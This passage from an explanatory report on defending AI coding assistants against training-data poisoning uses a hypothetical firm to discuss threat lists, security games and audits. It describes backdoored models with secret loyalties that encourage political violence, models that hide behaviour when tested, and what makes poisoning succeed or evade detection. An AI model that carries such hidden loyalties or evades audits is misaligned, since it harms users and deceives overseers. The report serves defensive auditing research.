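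| Manage backups | Routine clearing of old files | Deletes the only good copy | Any customer |

The table has no column for the principal because the method doesn't need one. It includes people who have never dealt with Brackenware, such as soldiers and account holders, whom a list of customers would omit.

The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. Hu and colleagues studied an agent that produced a fixed command. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, such as by adding a different flaw to each program it edits. An agent would need some of that ability to approve a flawed change to a bank's code. Brackenware should keep this attack on the list, because an engineer or contractor has much more control over training than someone who publishes web pages, but it has less reason to think an outsider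 could carry it out.

The trigger can also be a whole situation rather than a particular word or file name. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a security researcher planted the same backdoor in five openly available models, triggered by a context that the model recognised from many small cues. A defender who searched the training data for suspicious phrases would have none to find, but testing the model in its users' ordinary situations might still set the backdoor off. The researcher adds that such triggers are harder to train and that a model may learn the wrong cue. The behaviour could then appear in similar situations too, giving a tester a better chance of seeing it.

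This approach has gaps. An arbitrary password won't turn up in a copy of a customer's files unless the attacker has put it there. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download may never learn who uses it. Even Brackenware may not know that a bank has connected the assistant to its payroll system until something goes wrong. The approach can also overlook harms that require no special ability. A review of dangerous abilities would probably pass a chatbot that mildly prefers one vaccine maker, because the chatbot is only answering questions.

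### Starting from past cases

Past attacks are useful because they show what real attackers wanted. But the public record contains only a few observed campaigns and many more experiments.

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that the articles might be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models. If so, the inputs are questions about subjects such as the war in Ukraine, and the behaviour is repeating the Kremlin's claims. The victims are the people who ask those questions, and the principal is the Russian state.

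Anyone can see what the network publishes, but its aim of influencing AI training is inferred, and researchers disagree about the effect. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern found that chatbots repeated disinformation in only about 5% of answers. They thought the main cause was a shortage of reliable material on certain topics.

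Neither result proves that the network poisoned anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a chatbot that cites a Pravda site may have just found it in a search. A defender can check this by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the false claims disappear, the problem is probably in the search results, and the developer can fix it by blocking the sites. If they remain, the developer has a reason to check the training data.

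Graf and colleagues studied whether propaganda could get into training data through comments on other people's web pages. They simulated this without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, and they estimated that about 0.13% of attempted insertions would survive collection and filtering. Insertions at that rate would still affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to a typical training dataset. To place 250 documents, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor described earlier, they thought an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages.

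Their study also provides some evidence about which targets suit this route. Some developers use an AI model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulation, this removed the poison intended to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims intended to change a model's beliefs survived. Developers that rewrite their data should therefore pay particular attention to false claims and slanted opinions. Automated advertisements were not a practical route, because their content didn't appear in the collected text.

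Graf and colleagues warn that speakers of less common languages may be especially vulnerable. There is far less text online in Icelandic than in English, for example, so a propagandist could write a noticeable share of it. A team that tests only in English could easily leave these speakers off its list.

Companies have an obvious motive to poison training data to promote their products, but it is hard to say how often anyone has done so. They openly pay consultants to get chatbots to mention their products, much as they pay for help with search rankings. A printer maker that praises its printers on its own website is advertising, but it would be poisoning the data if it posted thousands of fake reviews intending AI developers to collect them, though that intent is often hard to establish.

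The experiments that taught models to prefer one company to another were only demonstrations. In Graf and colleagues' tests with the most poison, the models favoured the chosen company in 71% to 74% of comparisons before fine-tuning, compared with 52% to 55% for clean models. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect in the larger models. A company like Brackenware, which downloads a base model and fine-tunes it, can't assume that its own fine-tuning will do the same, because it uses different data. It should ask its finished assistant to compare cloud providers, databases and other expensive products, where changing a few decisions could repay the cost of an attack.

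Some activists want AI models to work less well. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn to draw the wrong thing. Its makers want to raise the cost of training on pictures without permission, so that companies will pay artists instead. In January 2026 an anonymous group behind a project called Poison Fountain asked website owners to help supply AI developers with faulty data. The group said it wanted to damage AI systems because it considered them a threat to humanity. Both campaigns have participants, but it isn't clear whether either has harmed a leading commercial model.

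A list of principals would probably omit these activists. Artists might benefit if AI companies started to pay them, but the model's faulty output doesn't serve any particular artist, and Poison Fountain's supporters want no advantage for themselves. The defender can leave the entry for the principal blank and list the developer and its users as victims. Ordinary performance tests should reveal general damage, but the defender needs a separate test to find damage to how the model handles one programming language or one kind of picture.

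### Why detected cases are a biased sample

The cases above were all easy to discover. The activists announced what they were doing, the Pravda sites are public, and the researcher who weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards is well known for publicising such tricks. Someone who wanted a bank's coding assistant to write weak login code would try much harder to keep the attack secret.

The record of known attacks can be very misleading because defenders discover some kinds of attack more often than others. Suppose 10 attacks are conspicuous and 40 are quiet, and defenders discover 80% of the conspicuous ones but only 5% of the quiet ones. They will know about eight conspicuous attacks and two quiet ones, although quiet attacks are four times as common. Defenders who copied the proportions in the record would devote most of their testing to the rarer kind of attack.

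Quiet attacks can go undiscovered or unreported. Banerjee points out that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. A mild bias may do so little harm to each person that nobody complains. A company that finds poison in its own data may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or because its lawyers or an intelligence agency have asked it to.

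Defenders can make the bias worse by building their tests from known cases. If they test mainly for gibberish and Russian propaganda, they will mainly find those attacks, and the next version of the list will seem to confirm the first.

Experiments are biased in a different way, because researchers tend to choose payloads that they can measure. A program can check whether an answer contains a particular command, but slightly worse advice about a vaccine is much harder to score, especially when experts disagree about the best advice. The number of papers about a payload is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers want it. Experiments are better evidence of what an attacker with a given level of access could achieve.

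Known attacks are a good reason to add a target to the list, but their absence is only a weak reason to leave one off. How weak depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. If a popular chatbot started to produce gibberish in ordinary conversations, thousands of people would complain within hours, so a lack of complaints is good evidence that it hasn't happened. If a coding agent ran a strange command only in one bank's folders, the only person to see it might be an engineer who assumed it was a bug, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence.

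### Combining the results

Brackenware has six entries from its table of attackers and five from its table of abilities. Past cases suggest two more: activists' faulty code in the base model's training data, and slanted comparisons between databases. It can probably leave out propaganda about Ukraine, since customers don't ask a coding assistant about the war, although the base model may well have been trained on some.

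Some of the 13 entries overlap. The state in the first table wants to weaken the radio maker's code, and the second table has an entry for copying the same company's encryption code. The behaviours differ, but Brackenware can look for both in the same test tasks. It shouldn't merge them into one entry called "attack on the radio maker", because a tester who looked only for flaws in the code could miss a command that sent the code to someone else.

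One method can also supply details that another leaves blank. The folder backdoor has a bank as its victim but no principal, and the table of attackers suggests at least two. A criminal gang that uploaded the base model wouldn't know Brackenware's customers, so it would probably choose the names of large, famous banks as its trigger. The engineer with a grievance knows the customers and would choose the biggest of them. If Brackenware's banks are small, the gang's trigger might never appear in their files, but the engineer's would. Testers should therefore try folders with the names of Brackenware's own customers first, then add a few famous banks in case a customer deals with one.

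Each entry should include the reason it is on the list, so that Brackenware knows when to change it. If the radio maker cancels its contract, Brackenware can remove the entries about military communications, unless another customer does similar work. If Brackenware gives the assistant access to email, it needs to add entries for messages that the assistant might forward, delete or send in somebody else's name. Even with only four customers and 13 entries, a small company is unlikely to have time to test everything equally well.

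## Ranking the list when attackers can adapt

Brackenware has to decide which of its 13 entries to test first and how much time to spend on each, based on what the attacker would gain, how feasible the attack is and how much harm it would do. The gain and the harm can be very different. A gang might sell access to a bank's computers for $500,000, after which the bank loses $20 million. In contrast, a cloud provider that bribes its way into the assistant's recommendations might gain roughly what the customers overpay.

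### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The usual way to combine these considerations is to multiply them: Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability that somebody attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The attacker's gain has no factor of its own, but it affects the threat, because people are more likely to attempt attacks that pay. Suppose Brackenware makes these guesses for the coming year:

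| Entry | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak login code for a bank | 10% | 50% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Security flaws in the radio maker's code | 5% | 40% | $30 million | $600,000 |
| Slanted comparisons between databases | 20% | 30% | $2 million | $120,000 |

Login code comes first, although somebody is twice as likely to tamper with the database comparisons.

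The US Department of Homeland Security has used this kind of formula to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised it in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), partly because an intelligent attacker, unlike an earthquake, can choose a target in response to the defence. If a gang hears how carefully Brackenware checks login code, it can target the packages that the assistant installs instead, so the 10% in the table may have been a good estimate only until Brackenware acted on it.

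Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give two examples. In the first, a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and the attacker finds out the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker carries out the middle one, so the attacks the defender thought most likely never happen. In the second, an attacker who doesn't know what will work tries whatever the defender rates as most likely to succeed, so the ranking comes true, as it would even if it were random.

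Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for whichever one happens by splitting the defence. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will switch to A if it won't, which gives a 40% chance of choosing A. Defending only against B, the attack more likely to succeed, then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Somebody planning to poison Brackenware's assistant could do similar research, since the base model is public and anyone can experiment on a copy.

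A record of past attacks can mislead in the same way. In another of their invented cases, both highly skilled and ordinary attackers succeeded about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary ones 5% and 10%. But most of the type A attackers were highly skilled and most of the type B attackers were not, so 46% of all type A attacks had succeeded and only 11% of type B, which makes A look like the weak point. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers move to B, more of their attacks will succeed.

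Another of Cox's objections was that the factors can be correlated. Suppose that Brackenware checks its contractor's data only every other week, and that an attack always works in an unchecked week and never in a checked one. An attacker who knows the schedule attacks in every unchecked week and no others. Threat and vulnerability each average 50%, so their product is 25%, but an attack succeeds in 50% of weeks.

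The product also doesn't show where the defender's time would reduce risk the most. If 20 days of testing would halve the $1 million risk from login code, each day removes $25,000 of risk. If two days would remove $240,000 of a $300,000 risk from malicious packages, each day removes $120,000. Brackenware should start with the packages, although their score is lower.

Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, complained that these toy examples did not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. This is true, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads. Brackenware can still use the product to set aside entries that are both unlikely and fairly harmless, and to record its guesses where colleagues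 can dispute them. It shouldn't use the product alone to divide its testing among the remaining entries.

### Some targets are easier to poison

Researchers have measured how much vulnerability varies between targets, so the vulnerability factor need not be a pure guess. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks meant to make a model fail for one group of people while it works normally for everyone else. One of the models in the study guessed people's gender from photographs. The easiest group to attack was Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by about 15 percentage points. An attacker willing to harm any of several groups can therefore choose one that is easy to attack.

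Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found that neither a group's size nor a model's original accuracy on it was a good predictor of how much poison an attack on that group needed. They attacked a simple model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, targeting 2,736 groups defined by characteristics such as occupation and education. The amount of poison needed to make the model wrong about half of a group varied greatly.

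A better predictor was how much worse a model has to fit the other data in order to misclassify the group. Rose and colleagues looked for models that misclassified the group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible, and compared their fit with the ordinary model's. If the difference was small, the group was easy to attack, because the rest of the data did little to prevent the error. A defender can calculate this without carrying out an attack, but has to do it separately for each group. The evidence comes from simple models with two possible answers.

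Individual inputs also differ in how easy they are to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make an image classifier mistake each of 100 pictures of aeroplanes for each of nine other classes. They repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

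They also found ways to predict the difficulty from clean models. One is to train a model many times from different random starting points and check, after every pass through the data, whether it classifies the picture correctly. The proportion of correct answers is the picture's "ergodic prediction accuracy". In the main experiment, they checked each picture 4,000 times. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes with the highest scores and 94% of the time on those with the lowest.

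Clean models already get some low-scoring pictures wrong, which weakens the evidence from this gap. A second experiment avoided this problem by using only pictures that every clean model classified correctly by the end of training, and one attack method still succeeded on 95% of the low scorers and 50% of the high scorers. The finished model's confidence was not an adequate substitute for the score. In one test, the model was more than 99% confident about both groups of pictures, but attacks succeeded on about 47% of one group and 90% of the other.

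Another measure, the "poisoning distance", needs only the finished model. It is the smallest single adjustment to the model's parameters, towards a chosen wrong answer, that makes the model give that answer. Calculating it for all nine wrong answers took 1.3 seconds per picture.

A defender with a small image classifier can estimate vulnerability before an attack, but not very reliably. When Xu and colleagues chose aeroplane pictures at random, prediction accuracy correlated only weakly with the success of one attack method (−0.14, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation) and more strongly with the success of another (−0.51). It did not consistently predict success on a harder task with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues left out backdoors because a backdoor's difficulty depends largely on its trigger.

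There is less evidence for language models. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 language models on data meant to make them mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever they did a particular writing task. The attacks succeeded 39% of the time on average when the task was to write a poem from a title, but only 12% when it was to write a story from given facts. Longer answers were harder to poison, and model size hardly mattered.

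Sun and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether an attack would have low, medium or high success. It was right 38% and 48% of the time on two unseen tasks. When they added the typical length of the task's input and trained the program on two tasks instead of one, its accuracy rose to 83% and 75%. With only three tasks, it is hard to know whether input length explains the difference. A program that always predicted "low" might also have done well on the task where attacks usually failed. Brackenware knows what its customers ask for and how long the answers are, so it could use a similar forecast as a rough guide.

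Vulnerability also depends on the defence. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that backdoors in image classifiers became harder to remove as the attacker added more poison, but also easier to detect. If the defender is good at both, the attacker has to compromise between using enough poison to survive removal and little enough to avoid detection. If Brackenware improves its detection or removal, it should estimate the vulnerabilities again.

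### Security games

Cox prefers that the defender instead work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. Security games are a mathematical version of this idea. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines them as games in which the defender has limited resources to cover a set of targets, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. In the Stackelberg version, the defender commits to covering each target with a certain probability. The attacker learns these probabilities and chooses the target with the highest expected gain.

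An attacker who watches an airport for a month may learn how often the police check each road, but not which road they will check tomorrow. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), Los Angeles International Airport began using such a game in 2007 to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals followed in 2009.

Suppose Brackenware can audit each new release of its assistant for poisoning aimed at one target. An attack on target A is worth 10 to the attacker, and an attack on target B is worth 6. If the audit checks the target that was attacked, it always finds the attack and the attacker gets nothing. The game is zero-sum, meaning Brackenware loses whatever the attacker gains.

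A fixed ranking puts A first, so Brackenware audits A every time. The attacker chooses B and gains 6.

Brackenware can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that it audits A, so that it audits B with probability 1 − p. An attack on A succeeds only when Brackenware audits B, so it is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average. An attack on B is worth 6 × p. Raising p makes A less attractive and B more attractive, and the attacker will take whichever is better, so Brackenware should make them equal:

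10 × (1 − p) = 6 × p, which gives p = 10/16 = 62.5%.

Brackenware audits A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5% of the time. Either attack is then worth 3.75 to the attacker on average, down from 6 under the fixed ranking. If an attack costs 4 to carry out, it is no longer worth attempting.

Suppose there is a third target, C, worth 8, that Brackenware left off its list. The attacker chooses C and gains 8, and the division between A and B makes no difference.

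Had C been on the list, Brackenware would have made all three equally attractive. Call the attacker's average gain v. To reduce a target worth 10 to v, Brackenware must audit it with probability 1 − v/10, and the same goes for the others. Since it audits one target each time, the probabilities must add up to 1:

(1 − v/10) + (1 − v/6) + (1 − v/8) = 1, which gives v = 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 5.1.

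Brackenware would audit A about 49% of the time, C 36% and B 15%. Adding C raises the calculated loss from 3.75 to 5.1, but the real loss with C missing was 8.

Feasibility can change the order. Suppose that, without an audit, an attack on A works 40% of the time and one on B works 95% of the time. A is then worth 4 on average and B 5.7, so with only these two targets, Brackenware should audit B about 59% of the time.

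### What the example assumes

The calculation requires Brackenware to know what each target is worth to the attacker, which is probably the number it knows least about. If B is really worth 9, the 62.5% rule lets the attacker gain about 5.6 from it. With the right value, Brackenware could have limited the gain to about 4.7. In practice, attackers' gains also differ from defenders' losses. Korzhyk and colleagues note that none of the deployed security games are zero-sum.

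The attacker in the example knows the audit probabilities, but in a zero-sum game the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker can observe it. An attacker who can't see the audits can still work out what a sensible defender would do. Some attackers won't do this reasoning. If the attacker always chooses the most valuable target, auditing A every time would stop it completely, whereas the random policy would let it gain 3.75. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which defenders did better when they allowed for imperfectly rational opponents.

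Audits can also miss attacks. If an audit of the right target finds the attack only half the time, Brackenware should audit A 87.5% of the time, and the attacker gains about 5.6. If audits succeed 40% of the time or less, Brackenware should audit A every time, because A is at least as attractive as B even when it is always audited. Audits for secret loyalties may be about this unreliable, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually missed them even when they knew the principal. In that case, better audits would help Brackenware more than a better way of dividing them between A and B.

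The attacker in the example chooses one target, but the same poisoned dataset could contain attacks on both. Korzhyk and colleagues found that many of their results no longer hold when the attacker can hit several targets at once. If Brackenware removes only the attack it finds, it should always audit A, because it would then lose 6 from B, compared with an average of 7.5 under the random policy. If it discards the whole model after finding any attack, attacking both targets is a mistake for the attacker, because an audit of either one would stop both attacks.

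### When a fixed ranking is enough

Randomising is useful only if the attacker can respond to the policy. If the attacker planted the poison before Brackenware chose its defence, and could not have predicted that defence, the target is already fixed. Suppose Brackenware thinks there is a 70% chance that the poison is aimed at A and a 30% chance that it is aimed at B. Auditing A leaves an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and auditing B leaves 0.7 × 10 = 7. The random policy still leaves 3.75, so Brackenware should audit A.

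The base model is roughly in this position. Its uploader had probably never heard of Brackenware, so the company can rank the targets for that attack by expected harm, adjust for the cost and reliability of each test, and work down the list. But the contractor's employee and the two possible rogue engineers can add data before every release and may know what the company tested last time. For their likely targets, Brackenware should keep some of its testing random and make a new random choice of target for each release, since an engineer could easily predict a policy of alternating between A and B.

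A fixed order also makes sense when the attacker wants only one thing. A state that wants to eavesdrop on the radio maker's customers gains nothing from attacking a bank's login code, however poorly Brackenware checks it. The state might still choose between adding flaws to the radio maker's code and stealing the encryption keys. Brackenware could therefore always test the radio maker's work but vary the behaviour it looks for.

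### Who should see the list

An attacker who can read the candidate list can look for a target that isn't on it. This is a good reason to keep the list secret, but not everything Brackenware might disclose needs the same secrecy. In the zero-sum example, publishing the audit probabilities doesn't help the attacker, because the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows them. Publishing the target chosen for the next audit would let the attacker avoid it. Brackenware should also keep its exact test questions private, because an insider could train the assistant to behave well on them.

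Publishing the list has advantages as well as drawbacks. Outsiders may notice who is missing from it, such as speakers of Icelandic or a soldier whose radio depends on the code. Keeping the list secret also does little against an engineer who helped write it, and could protect an executive who removed his own name from it.

The three-target example allows a rough comparison between publishing the list and keeping it secret. Suppose that Brackenware's list omits C, but that somebody would point this out if the list were published, and Brackenware would correct it. The loss is 5.1 with the corrected list. With the secret list, it is 3.75 if the attacker chooses A or B and 8 if the attacker chooses C, so secrecy is better only if the chance of C being chosen is below about 32%. That might be true of a stranger who assumes that Brackenware has thought of everything, but an insider would always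 choose C. If nobody outside would have spotted the omission, publication only helps the attacker find C.

Disclosure can also deter attackers. Brown and Cox suggest that credible information about a defender's research and countermeasures could persuade attackers that an attack isn't worth attempting. This works only if the defence is strong, so a company whose audits find one attack in ten would do better to keep that figure secret.

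Research on difficulty raises a similar problem, since an attacker could use it to find easy targets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the risk limited, because attackers could already find easy targets by trying several attacks. Their argument is reasonable for small image classifiers, which are cheap to train, but less reassuring for large language models, where each trial may be expensive and a good forecast would save the attacker a lot of money.

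Brackenware could get most of the benefit of scrutiny by showing the full list to a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers should include people who know its customers' work, such as a bank's security staff, and at least one person whom its executives can't dismiss. Brackenware could then publish its general method and the kinds of harm it tests for, but not the names, test questions or results for particular targets. A reviewer might leak the list or work for an attacker, so Brackenware should choose its audits as if the attacker had read the list.

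## Testing data and models for the listed targets

A defender can use an entry on a candidate list to search the training data, question the model and test it in the situation the entry describes. For the entry about security flaws in the radio maker's code, Brackenware can search its fine-tuning examples for the radio maker's name and ask the assistant whether it treats any customer's code differently. It can also give the assistant ordinary jobs from the radio maker's files and have a security engineer look for flaws in the results. The assistant will make some mistakes in any company's code, so Brackenware also needs a control test that repeats the same jobs with another company's name and counts the flaws again.

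The most direct evidence about how well such tests work comes from Lamerton and Roger, who in May 2026 audited models they knew to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The researchers repeated the audit with different amounts of information about the loyalty, which shows how much a correct entry on the list helps.

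### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each of three training datasets on how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. In the dataset with 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations that got the top rating were poisoned. With 6.25% poison, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and with 3.125%, one of three. A random hundred would contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the model probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations it saw.

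The researchers argue that finding one such conversation is enough to start an investigation, because nobody has an innocent reason to train an assistant on practical guidance for political violence. Their argument is persuasive for their data. However, the monitor had no list of targets, and its instructions mentioned neither the politician nor loyalty. It succeeded because the examples were blatant. A conversation that taught a coding assistant to prefer one cloud provider would look like ordinary advice, and a monitor with the same instructions would probably miss it.

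Small random samples will also probably miss poison that is very rare. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor described earlier made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so a defender would have to sample roughly 600,000 documents to expect to find one. Haiku gave its top rating to 2% of clean conversations, a rate that would produce about 12,000 false alarms in a sample of that size.

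Knowing the target makes the search much smaller. If 300 of Brackenware's 50,000 fine-tuning examples mention the radio maker, a security engineer can read them all. The company can also compare how often different names appear. If one cloud provider appears in 900 examples and each of its main rivals in about 100, somebody should find out why, although the contractor's staff may simply use that provider.

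Banerjee and Aarne consider it an open problem whether a defender who knows the bad behaviour can reliably find the examples responsible for it. They think this is easier than finding unknown poison, because there may not be many kinds of catastrophic behaviour to search for. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the data filters they tested did not reliably remove the poison, even when the defender knew the target. Brackenware therefore can't treat a search that finds no poison as proof that its fine-tuning data is safe. It can't search the base model's training data at all, so it has to test the assistant as well.

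### Asking the model

All of Lamerton and Roger's tests on models were black-box tests, meaning that the auditor sees what the model writes but not its internal workings. They used five static techniques, which rely on prompts written in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of the model's answer and letting it finish
- doing the same with notes that the model supposedly writes for itself
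- dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a piece of text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

For each technique and level of knowledge, the researchers wrote 10 prompts and ran each one three times, which gave 30 answers per model. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked these by hand.

They tested seven loyal models. Three differed in size, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a fourth was a version of the 7-billion-parameter model with a less selective loyalty. The other three also had 7 billion parameters, but poison made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of their training data. The table gives the highest detection rate that any technique achieved on any model in each group.

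| Level | What the auditor knows | First four models | Diluted-poison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The trigger, but not the principal | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the trigger | 17% | 3% |
| 5 | Both | 33% | 10% |

The 0% results at the first three levels cover 3,150 answers. A single result of 0 out of 30 is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 11%, but a technique that worked 1% of the time would probably have succeeded at least once in that many attempts. Versions of the models without the loyalty also scored 0% at every level after the manual check.

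It is surprising that knowing the trigger did not help at all. One possible reason is that the auditor still had to get the model to name the politician, whereas an auditor at level 4 could put the name in the question. The results at level 4 varied by technique:

| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, less selective | 32 billion | Diluted poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | 17% | 7% | 10% | 0–3% |
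| Start of the answer | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Start of private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text continuation | 3% | 0% | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| Model writes both sides | 10% | 0% | 10% | 7% | 0% |

The 17% is five answers out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. In an earlier write-up with only 10 answers per technique, Lamerton and Roger reported that direct questions never worked at levels 1 to 4. A technique with a 10% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so small samples can make a useful technique look worthless. But if the later rates are right, direct questions had only about a 1% chance of failing every time on all four models, so something else may have changed between the two versions.

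The later rates might also be slightly too high. Lamerton and Roger say they confirmed 71 of the 106 answers the judge flagged, but the detections in their full results add up to 103. If some of the 103 detections are unconfirmed, the true rates are lower.

A real auditor would have more trouble than the researchers recognising a successful answer. Models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions, so the researchers counted an answer only if it gave the right politician, trigger and behaviour. An auditor at level 4 doesn't know the trigger. If the model claimed to serve the politician whenever the politician asked it for help, the researchers could reject the answer as invented, but the auditor would have to investigate it.

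Even at level 5, most answers revealed nothing. Averaged over the five techniques, the detection rate was 5% to 17% for the first four models and 4% or less for the models with diluted poison.

### Realistic situations

A direct question works only if the model describes its own behaviour, and it may not do so even if it can. An auditor can instead create a situation in which the behaviour should appear. When Lamerton and Roger used conversations written to contain both the trigger and the right politician, the first four models showed the loyalty in 70% to 77% of the conversations, and the models with diluted poison showed it in 56% to 65%. An auditor with such conversations would need only a few attempts to see it.

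Real auditors have to write their own conversations. To test how well this works, the researchers used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model plays the user in a long conversation and another scores the transcript for signs of trouble. They ran 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models scored close to the ordinary ones, and a manual check of the transcripts from the first three levels found no case of the loyalty.

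At level 5, where Petri had a description of both the user and the politician, the researchers found loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of conversations with the first four models. However, some ordinary models behaved the same way. The smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal model of the same size. Small models often have weak safeguards, and this one would help an extremist without being loyal to anybody. An auditor who saw only the loyal model's transcripts could have correctly concluded that it was loyal, but based on behaviour that ordinary models also show.

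The models with diluted poison were harder still. Petri set off the loyalty in three of its 20 level 5 conversations with one of them and in none with the other two, although all three models had shown it in more than half of the purpose-written conversations. Lamerton and Roger think the loyalty was so narrow that it often failed to appear in conversations unlike those in the training data. Such a loyalty would also be less useful to an attacker, but an auditor could have the right principal, trigger and behaviour on the list and still miss it because the test conversation had the wrong tone.

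Some triggers are much less sensitive. The file-path backdoor described earlier, for example, did not depend on an exact path, so Brackenware can expect scenario tests to work better for folder names than for a loyalty that depends on a customer's attitudes.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which Kwon and colleagues list as a general problem for behavioural tests. It was a particular problem here because the loyalty was meant to appear only when the conversation seemed real. Brackenware could reduce the risk by using its customers' past jobs, with their permission, instead of inventing short exercises. It should keep the original file names, unfinished notes and irrelevant code, since a tidy folder with one obvious security task looks like a test.

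### Control tests with similar names

As a control test, Lamerton and Roger repeated their level 5 questions to the 7-billion model with four other politicians' names. The right name produced a detection in 18% of 50 answers (nine answers), and the other four in 4% to 8% (two to four answers). With so few detections, the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the Petri conversations, the right politician also stood out on three of the four scores. At level 4, the Petri conversations showed no meaningful difference between the names.

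Sample size mattered here too. The earlier write-up by Lamerton and Roger used 10 answers per name and found no meaningful difference with the static techniques. At the detection rates measured later, 10 answers would produce about two detections for the right name and zero or one for each of the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Kwon and colleagues recommend controls of this kind for any list of principals, in situations where the principal's interests are at stake. Choosing the comparison is difficult. If Brackenware compares the country's largest bank with a village savings club, the assistant's code may differ for good reasons. Brackenware may also miss a loyalty that extends to both names if it compares two that are very similar.

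The less selective model shows how this can happen. It displayed the loyal behaviour in 77% of purpose-written conversations about the politician it was loyal to, in nine out of 17 about a similar politician, and in none of 11 about the politician least affected. An auditor who used only the similar politician as a control would have seen 77% against 53%, and might have concluded that the model was dangerous in general but loyal to nobody. Using several controls, some close and some distant, would have shown how the behaviour varied between politicians.

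Comparing how a model treats different users can be as informative as comparing how it treats the people they ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, without telling it what to look for. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found this when it could only chat with the model. When it also had a tool that made the model write typical user messages, the investigator found messages from users who claimed to work for Anthropic, then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

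Brackenware can run similar comparisons for most of the entries on its list. For the radio maker, it could ask the assistant to complete the same 100 jobs under the company's real name and under two invented ones. Suppose a security engineer who can't see the names finds serious flaws in 12 of the programs written under the real name, and in three and four of those written under the invented names. That would justify investigating, but not yet accusing anyone, because the real name might have led the assistant to attempt more complicated encryption.

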